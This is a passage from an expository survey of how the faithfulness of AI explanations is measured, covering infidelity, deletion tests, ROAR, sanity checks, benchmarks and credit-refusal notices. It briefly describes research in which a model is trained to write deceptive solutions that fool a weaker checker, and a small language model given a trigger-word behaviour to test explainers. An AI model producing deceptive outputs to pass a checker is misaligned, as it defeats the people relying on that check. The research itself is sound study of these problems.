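The reward doesn't depend on whether a person likes the explanation. A model loses the reward whenever it cites a word that made no difference, so it can't earn a high reward by mentioning everything.

The researchers scored the results by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across all questions. Training raised it from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question the model had not trained on. If half the insertions change the answer and both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means $M$ and $I$ agree in about 83% of cases. A model trained only to predict which insertions would change its answer still failed to mention them in its explanations.

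The training did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on random words, got somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on stated opinions did not make it better at disclosing the influence of random words. Another model showed no transfer in either direction. The reward also covers only the factor the researchers inserted, so an explanation can correctly mention "secretly" and still leave out everything else that affected the answer.

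Another approach is to reward solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to judge solutions to school maths problems. They trained a larger model both to write correct solutions that the small one would accept (its honest role) and to write wrong solutions that would fool it (its deceptive role). They then trained the small model to catch the deceptive solutions. The training used no human ratings. As it went on, people working under time limits became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones.

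This addresses the problem Wen and colleagues studied, where people accept wrong answers because they can't check them. It does not ensure fidelity, since a model can write a correct and easily checked solution that has little to do with how it found the answer. This may not matter for a maths problem, because the reader can verify each step. A rejected loan applicant has no proof to check and needs to know which factors the bank's model actually used.

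## How is fidelity measured without human subjects?

A bank can check whether high debts really led a model to refuse an applicant by lowering the debts on the application, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. This test does not require anyone's opinion of the explanation. Many computational measures of fidelity refine it.

### Why leave people out?

Raters usually can't tell whether an explanation matches the model, as Herman's argument assumes. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, concludes that tests that depend on people cannot establish whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision, and adds that they take a lot of effort. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call such tests expensive and subjective. To repeat a user study, researchers have to recruit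 new people, who may differ from the first group, whereas anyone with the code and data can rerun a computation. But computation can be slow. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, SHAP took about 18 hours to explain some 2,000 models, and another explainer exceeded a two-week limit.

Carmichael and Scheirer also argue that if an explanation is unfaithful, it doesn't matter whether people trust it or find it useful. This is right if the purpose is transparency, but less convincing if a user only wants to know when to overrule the model.

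One of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for measuring fidelity is not to ask people to judge the quality of explanations, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. This rules out asking for opinions about an explanation, but not forward simulation. The rule has an exception for models that people can read, like the one in the bail study, but a program can also compare explanations with those models.

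They also reject scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as correct. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks for testing explanations, includes text snippets that human annotators marked as supporting the right answer. An explainer that picks out the same snippets agrees with the annotators, but the model may have used something else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images, so the model may learn to look for the stamp. If researchers scored heatmaps against tumours outlined by doctors, an explainer that correctly highlighted the stamp would score badly.

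Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out inferring fidelity from how well users perform, for the reason their punctuation heatmap illustrates. They want researchers to apply the same tests to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, because that claim also needs to be checked.

The remaining tests also make assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature, without endorsing them: that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives them similar outputs, and that each part of an input contributes independently of the others. All three can fail, and the bail study is a counterexample to the first. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to keep proving that explainers are not perfectly faithful, because any explanation that simplifies a model will be wrong somewhere. They ask for measures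 of how faithful an explanation is, which would let researchers say when it is faithful enough to use.

### Agreement with the model's outputs

If an explanation can make predictions itself, as a rule list can, the simplest measure is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model:

$$\text{agreement} = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[g(x) = f(x)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the explanation, and $\mu$ is the distribution of cases, such as the bank's actual applicants.

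Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, extend this to explanations of single decisions. Suppose the bank tells an applicant, "We refused you because your debts exceed half your income." If that condition holds for 200 applicants and the model refused 180 of them, the explanation scores 0.9. Formally, the score is the probability that the model gives another case $x'$ the same output as $x$, if the explanation of $x$ also applies to $x'$:

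$$m(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr]$$

The fidelity score depends on who applies, so a bank that opens a branch in a different region would have to measure it again. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

They also measure whether cases with identical explanations get the same output. SHAP always passes this test because its contributions and a fixed constant add up to the model's output, so identical explanations imply identical outputs. LIME can fail it. If every applicant gets a different explanation, no two applicants can be compared, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can then verify the score from examples.

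All these scores concern outputs, so the misleading explanations in the bail study would do well on them.

### Infidelity

To test the features themselves, researchers change them. Take a small model that adds up points against an applicant:

$$F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$$

Say $x_1$ is a missed payment, $x_2$ is high debts and $x_3$ is irregular income, where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. A missed payment adds two points. High debts and irregular income together add one point, but neither adds any alone. An applicant with all three features scores 3.

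Attribution A gives the features contributions of (2, 0.5, 0.5). Attribution B gives contributions of (3, 0, 0), which is simpler because it assigns the whole score to the missed payment. Both add up to the correct score of 3. A rater who likes short explanations would probably choose B.

Now remove one feature at a time by setting it to 0, and compare the actual fall in the score with the fall that each attribution predicts:

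| Feature removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by A | A's squared error | Fall predicted by B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| High debts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Irregular income | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | | | about 0.17 | | 1 |

B's error is six times as large as A's. This calculation is a case of explanation infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

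$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$\Phi(f,x)$ is the list of contributions, and $I$ is a perturbation, meaning the amount subtracted from each feature. For example, $I = (1, 0, 0)$ removes the missed payment. The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the fall the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual fall. $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages the squared difference over the perturbations the researcher chooses, and a lower average means the attribution is more faithful to the model.

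The attribution (2, 1, 1) would do better than A on this test, with no error, although it adds up to 4 points when the applicant has only 3. Yeh and colleagues show that the best attribution depends on the choice of perturbations, and that several well-known explainers are each optimal for some choice. If the researcher removes all the features at once, any attribution with the right total is optimal, and A and B tie. If the researcher removes groups of features with particular probabilities taken from game theory, the best attribution is the Shapley value, the division of credit that SHAP approximates, which is A in this example. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher reports the perturbations with it.

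Yeh and colleagues also define sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. High sensitivity would be a reason to distrust an explanation, but low sensitivity alone doesn't show that it is faithful. A bank's explanations would have zero sensitivity if every applicant received the same letter. They found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually reduced both sensitivity and infidelity, as long as the averaging was moderate.

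### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For a photograph with thousands of pixels, researchers often test only whether an explainer has ranked the pixels correctly by importance. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes an early version of this test. The researchers replaced small squares of an image with random values, following a heatmap's order of importance, and recorded the classifier's score as they went. They compared three explainers with a random order on 5,040 images from each of two collections.

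The resulting line is a deletion curve. If the heatmap has found the pixels that matter, the score drops quickly. One way to summarise the curve is to average the fall over $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and higher is better. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019), for example, uses eleven steps. *RISE* measures the area under the curve instead, so lower is better, and adds an insertion test that puts pixels back in order of importance and looks for a rapid rise.

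In the loan example, removing the missed payment first and then the other two takes the score from 3 to 1, 0 and 0. These are falls of 2, 3 and 3 from the original score, an average of 2.67. If the missed payment is removed last, the average is only 1.67. A and B both rank the missed payment first and the other two equal, so they get the same result, and the curve cannot show that B gives the missed payment one point too many.

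For texts, *ERASER* introduced a pair of related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when a researcher removes the words that the explanation marks as important. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only those words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, $r$ is the set of marked words, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because confidence falls sharply when the marked words are removed, and low sufficiency, because those words alone keep confidence close to its original level. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and the explanation marks the words "best" and "unpredictable". Confidence is 35% without those words and 80% with only those words.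 Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

An explainer could get a perfect sufficiency score by marking every word, so researchers fix in advance how many words it can mark. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses these measures to study language models with some components removed, tests the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words and word fragments. Sun uses a version that counts how often the model's answer changes instead of measuring its confidence. Higher sufficiency is better in that version, but lower is better in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which uses the difference in confidence. That paper also notes that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

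### Removing features and retraining

A photograph with blocks of random pixels looks like nothing in the model's training data. The model's score may drop because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with this through a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researchers remove the most important pixels, according to the explainer, from the images and train a new model on the altered data. The score is the loss of accuracy:

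$$\Delta(t) = \text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_t$$

where $\text{acc}_0$ is the accuracy with complete images and $\text{acc}_t$ is the accuracy of models trained without the top share $t$ of pixels. A large loss suggests that the explainer found pixels that carried information.

The researchers trained five models for each explainer and each share of pixels, so comparing four explainers at five levels would need 100 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For three explainers, including a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

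This doesn't prove that the original model ignored those pixels. If many pixels carry the same information, the new model can use the ones that are left, and the ROAR researchers note that accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. In a simple case from Zhou and colleagues, a model uses feature $x_1$, and an explainer correctly reports this. A new model trained without $x_1$ reaches the same accuracy with $x_2$, so the test counts the correct explanation as wrong. ROAR measures what the data contain more directly than what a particular model does, but a refused applicant wants to know about the particular model.

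### Does the explanation change when the model does?

An explainer that merely traced the outlines in a photograph might produce attractive heatmaps, but they would be the same for every model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a way to catch this. Researchers replace the model's trained parameters, or weights, with random numbers, explain the same image again and measure how similar the two heatmaps are:

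$$S = \text{sim}\bigl(E(f_{\theta}, x),\, E(f_{\theta'}, x)\bigr)$$

$E$ is the explainer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $\theta'$ the random ones. The similarity measure can be a rank correlation, which compares how the two explanations order the pixels by importance. A high $S$ is a bad sign, because it means the explanation barely changed when random weights destroyed everything the model had learned. The researchers randomise all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time.

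If the loan model's weights change from 2 and 1 to −1 and 4, the model becomes $-x_1 + 4x_2x_3$. The missed payment then counts in the applicant's favour, and the Shapley value changes from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 2, 2). An explanation that still counted the missed payment against the applicant would not describe the new model.

A related check is to train a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), such tests showed that some explainers, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, although they had performed well on other measures.

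*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened that verdict by showing that the results depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, and its heatmaps highlighted the correct object. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate an explainer, not to discard it. Passing doesn't prove fidelity either, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong each time.

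### Testing explainers on models with known answers

The surest way to check an explanation is to compare it with the truth, which requires a model whose workings are already known. Carmichael and Scheirer used models that add up separate parts:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

Each part $f_j$ uses only the features in the set $D_j$ and contributes $C_j$ to the output. The loan model has two parts, $2x_1$ and $x_2x_3$, which contribute 2 and 1.

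The model has a single contribution for high debts and irregular income together, but explainers such as SHAP and LIME give each feature its own number, so the two can't be compared directly. Carmichael and Scheirer wrote an algorithm called MatchEffects to make them comparable. It links a part of the model to a part of the explanation whenever they share a feature, then groups all parts that are linked directly or through other parts. Unless the parts within a group match exactly, it compares the model's total for the group with the explanation's total.

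For the loan model, the missed payment forms one group and the other two features form another. The true totals are (2, 1). A's totals match exactly, while B's are (3, 0), off by one point in each group. The comparison does not check how an explainer divides credit within a group, so (2, 4, −3) would also count as perfect. An explainer that put all the features in one group could even get a perfect score without revealing anything, so Carmichael and Scheirer also report how closely the groups correspond to the model's real parts.

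They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of which made no difference to the output, and discarded 16 formulas that did not produce real numbers. They tested five explainers on the rest, including LIME, SHAP and three others. PDP averages the model's output as one feature varies, MAPLE uses decision trees to choose similar cases and fits a weighted sum to them, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP for features that depend on each other. Every explainer became less accurate as the formulas gained more features and more interactions between them. SHAP did best overall and explained 91% of the formulas. LIME explained only 39%. When there were many features, the formulas it explained were mostly simpler ones, so its average error appeared to fall as features were added.

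Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data: house prices in Boston, criminal records from Florida (COMPAS), applications for home loans (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the cosine distance between the explained and true contributions, which is 0 when the two are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. The last column is the rank correlation between how well explainers predicted the model's output and how faithful they were.

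| Data | Model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Sum of curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.995 |
| Boston | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS | Sum of curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – | 0.800 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – | 1.000 |
| FICO | Sum of curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – | 0.200 |
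| FICO | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – | 0.800 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.410 |

The errors can hide whether an explainer captures the effect of an important feature. The Boston data, for example, include a feature based on the share of Black residents in each town. For the neural network, SHAP closely reproduced this feature's effect on predicted prices, whereas MAPLE missed it entirely and LIME recovered only its average.

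SHAP's lead is real, but it comes partly from treating each feature's contribution as the truth. If a model has no interactions between features, exact Shapley values equal these contributions, apart from a constant that Carmichael and Scheirer correct for. LIME instead estimates how fast the output changes near the input. Suppose a feature with value $x$ contributes $x^2$ points, and $x = 1$. The feature contributes 1 point, but a straight line fitted close to that value has a slope of 2, so multiplying the slope by the value gives 2 points. LIME would get the contribution wrong even though its slope is correct.

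In four of the seven rows, explainers that predicted the output well also tended to be faithful, but the link was weak in the other three. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee correct attribution. B, for example, gets the total of 3 right with the wrong parts. Carmichael and Scheirer also point out that in practice people can adjust an explainer's settings until the explanations "look right". The explanations would then depend on human approval, even without a user study.

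Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to rely on a known feature, so that explanations could be checked against it. They randomly labeled photographs of similar bird species, then altered every image that had received one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blur. Since nothing else in the pictures predicted the label, a model with high accuracy had to be using the alteration. SHAP, the best of five explainers, put an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered regions, which covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have put 40% there, and a perfect one close to 100%.

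### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks test more kinds of models and tend to find that the best explainer depends on the case. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. Every explainer they tried had almost no error on a plain weighted sum. The explainers did worse when one feature could cancel another, as when a drug that lowers fever makes a normal temperature less reassuring. On this task, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.09 or 0.18 for LIME, depending on its settings, and 0.47 for KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP.

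Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A good explainer should attribute that response to the trigger word. With the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger word. Shapley sampling assigned it 67%, LIME 37% and KernelSHAP 14%. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from an empty input, assigned it 4%. With a less reliable version, no explainer assigned it as much as 8%.

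The benchmark also revealed a fault in widely used software. DeepLIFT explains a neural network's output by tracing it back through the layers, and the version in the Captum library gave large attributions to features that made no difference to the answer. Its average error was 62.9, which fell to zero when the researchers applied a correction step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended it. People looking at the charts would have been unlikely to notice the fault.

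Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine explainers on silhouettes of birds, on sequences of numbers made from their outlines, and on tables. They defined the true importance of a part, such as a wing, as the change in the model's output when they removed it. The training data for this kind of test include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar input, and researchers do not have to retrain the model.

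The researchers scored each explainer by how much its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The best scores were 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for sequences. For tables, the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, scored 0.98, while LIME scored 0.56. But the researchers determined the true importance for tables by lowering each feature by a hundredth of its range instead of removing it, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient becomes the attribution with the least infidelity as such changes shrink towards zero. The near-perfect score therefore reflects how the researchers defined true importance more than it reflects the gradient's general quality.

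Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer was consistently close to the truth. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, also found no single best method, and warns companies against choosing an explainer by reputation when people will use the explanations to contest decisions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, had already reported that the field had no agreed measure, and recommended combining computation with tests on people. The number of metrics has since grown, and a 2026 review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues counted more than 400 for explanations.

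Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Bad results probably carry over better than good ones. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on simple additive models should not be expected to succeed on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. A bank could reasonably reject an explainer that failed such a test. If the explainer passed, the bank would still need to test it on its own model and applicants before relying on it.

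## Why do fidelity measures disagree?

Two testers can both measure fidelity correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same explanations. In the earlier loan model, $F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, a missed payment adds two points towards refusal, while high debts and irregular income add one point only when they occur together. For an applicant with all three, attribution A gives contributions of (2, 0.5, 0.5) and attribution C gives (2, 1, 1).

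| Removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by A | A's squared error | Fall predicted by C | C's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| High debts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Irregular income | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Debts and income together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removing one feature at a time gives no error for C and a mean error of about 0.17 for A, while removing debts and income together gives an error of 1 for C and none for A. No attribution can have zero error on both tests, because the numbers for debts and income would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. If a third test gives equal weight to removing debts, removing income and removing both, the best attribution gives debts and income ⅔ each and still has a mean error of about 0.11.

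### Three explanations, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model that gives a score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Each explanation gives every feature a number, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness it marks the two features with the highest numbers.

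| Explanation | Features marked | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first has zero infidelity because its numbers exactly match how much the score falls when each feature is removed on its own. But features 1 and 2 score only 1 point without the other two, so the first explanation has the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves that same 1 point and so lowers the score by 19 points, which gives the third explanation the best comprehensiveness.

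The model in the proof is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But the reversals depend on interactions between features. If the model were a plain sum, the true contributions would have zero infidelity, and the two largest would also give the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do. They are probably more common in large neural networks, which contain many interactions, than in simple credit scores.

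### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. They write a measure as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$, the rule $\ell$ assesses each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. For infidelity, each comparison is an altered input, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual fall (with a minus sign, so that higher is better), and the last step is an average. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with the marked features removed, and records the fall. A deletion curve also records falls, but it makes a comparison at every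 step.

Eight fidelity measures have been rewritten in this form. Some check whether an explanation's numbers predict changes in the model's score. Others check whether the score changes when the marked features change, or whether it stays about the same as long as those features are kept. The form does not cover ROAR, which trains a new model.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures might disagree. Researchers could have rival ideas of what fidelity is, they could share a general idea but fill in its details differently, or they could be measuring the same quantity with different errors. They argue for the second. More accurate measurement could resolve the third kind of disagreement but not the second, just as better thermometers wouldn't make a city's average temperature equal its highest.

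Fidelity is a kind of accuracy, so measuring it requires a definite claim, and what an explanation claims can be unclear. A letter that gives "high debts" as the reason for a refusal might mean that the applicant would have scored better without the debts, which comprehensiveness tests. It might also mean that the debts alone would have been enough for a refusal, which is closer to what sufficiency tests. A researcher therefore has to decide what the explanation means in its setting before choosing a measure.

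This is convincing for the eight measures, but all of them judge explanations by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal calculations would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a possible rival idea of fidelity and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

### The reasons on a credit refusal

Their test case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the "principal reasons". The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. The official commentary requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids lenders to leave out a principal one. It does not prescribe a method for choosing them, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

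Shanklin and colleagues say these requirements still apply to complex models. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars in which it had said so explicitly. In April 2026 it removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results even if the lender didn't intend them. Neither step changed the duty to send accurate notices.

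Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to split the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers considered several, but their illustration used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. An applicant who has had credit for four years, when compared with someone who has had it for 20, might receive "short credit history" as a reason, even if the bank regularly approves people with four years. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short.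 One of the commentary's examples compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing score.

Deciding how to treat interactions is harder. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

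| Factor | Shapley share | Fall if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor. A and C differ in the same way, since A contains the Shapley values and C contains the effects of single changes.

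Ranking the factors by single changes isn't clearly better. That notice would list credit history and credit use, and correcting both would lower the score by only 4 points, compared with 5.5 for correcting late payments and inquiries. The most helpful pair to correct is credit use and late payments, which would lower the score by 7 points, but those two factors aren't the top two in either ranking. Ranking by single changes also fails when an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one has no effect, so none of the penalty is attributed to either problem.

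Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat interactions. The law requires lenders to give the true principal reasons for a decision but does not say how to divide a joint effect. A lender that uses Shapley values has to explain why it should use shares of responsibility to choose what to tell an applicant, given that one purpose of the notice is to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

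### Missing parts and their replacements

Even when testers agree on the claim, removing features can distort the result. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in photographs in the order given by several explainers and in random order. At first, random masking lowered the classifier's score faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, an explainer that highlights connected regions. The random order was therefore the better explanation under the usual rule, which counts a faster drop in score as a sign of a better explanation.

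The likely cause is that random masking scatters dots across the picture, which makes it look less like a normal photograph than covering one patch does. The explainers that did best in the comparison also marked scattered pixels. When Wang and Wang masked random pixels from those Grad-CAM ranked highest, performance fell faster than when they followed Grad-CAM's own order or masked pixels completely at random. The deletion curve had measured both how important the pixels were and how strange the resulting image looked.

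Testers also have to fill in a value for a missing feature. Wang and Wang point out that nobody has justified any value as uninformative. A black patch could be part of a night sky, and a lender can infer a great deal from an income of zero.

Which explainer scores best can depend on what replaces the removed words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three explainers on a model that classified short texts as positive or negative. When the researchers deleted the important words, an explainer that works by deleting words did best, with an average fall of 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg, an explainer that uses likely substitutes for each word. When they replaced the important words with likely substitutes, Marg did best, with 0.391 against 0.378 for the deletion-based explainer. The third explainer, HEDGE, came last in both tests but first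 when the researchers blanked out the *unimportant* words, which resembles how HEDGE calculates its scores.

Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar another method is to it, not how faithful that method is. Their conclusion goes too far when the test matches a stated claim. If a bank says that deleting one entry from the credit file would change the decision, deleting that entry is the right check. But their criticism is fair when a researcher presents one kind of removal as a general test of fidelity.

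### Reliability and gaming

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested fidelity measures the way psychologists test questionnaires. They applied four explainers to a classifier of small photographs and added an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier. When they deleted the most important pixels first, either SHAP or a gradient-based explainer scored best, depending on whether they filled the gaps with random or average colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, the order reversed, and the edge detector was among the best because it ranks flat areas of colour as unimportant, and replacing those areas removes little that the classifier needs.

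To find out whether a measure ranked the explainers consistently from image to image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

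A low alpha doesn't prove that a measure is bad, because one explainer could be better for frogs and another for trucks. The low correlations between measures on the same explanations are stronger evidence of a problem. The correlation between a measure that deletes pixels in order of importance and one that changes a single pixel at a time ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the explainer. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one model and one task, and say their results show that these problems can occur, not that they always do.

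Using several measures helps only if they differ enough. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a later benchmark, also found substantial disagreement, but measures with similar formulas tended to give similar rankings. Three versions of a deletion test may therefore agree because they share a flaw. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used measures for language models' self-explanations to choose the most faithful explanations as worked examples for a model. These measures also often disagreed, and this affected which explanations were chosen and how much they helped.

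A score can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited how easy it is to tell texts with missing words from ordinary ones. They raised one explainer's comprehensiveness score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. With the same trick, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, higher than any real explainer had scored without it.

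Herman warned that selecting explainers by human approval could favour persuasive ones. A score like this could similarly favour explainers that do well on damaged text, even if no developer intends to cheat.

### What an exact attribution can leave out

An attribution can also meet its definition exactly and still fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies explainers that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. An explainer is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the number its own function would get alone.

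Suppose a model uses only income and gives a 30% chance of approval at a reference income of €20,000 and a 50% chance at the applicant's €40,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +20 percentage points. The attribution would be the same whether the chance of approval rose steadily with income or peaked at €35,000 and then fell, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

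The theorem generalises this example. A user looks at an attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. Let specificity be the chance of correctly answering "rises" and sensitivity the chance of correctly answering "falls", each for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear explainer,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

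A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to give a better combination than guessing.

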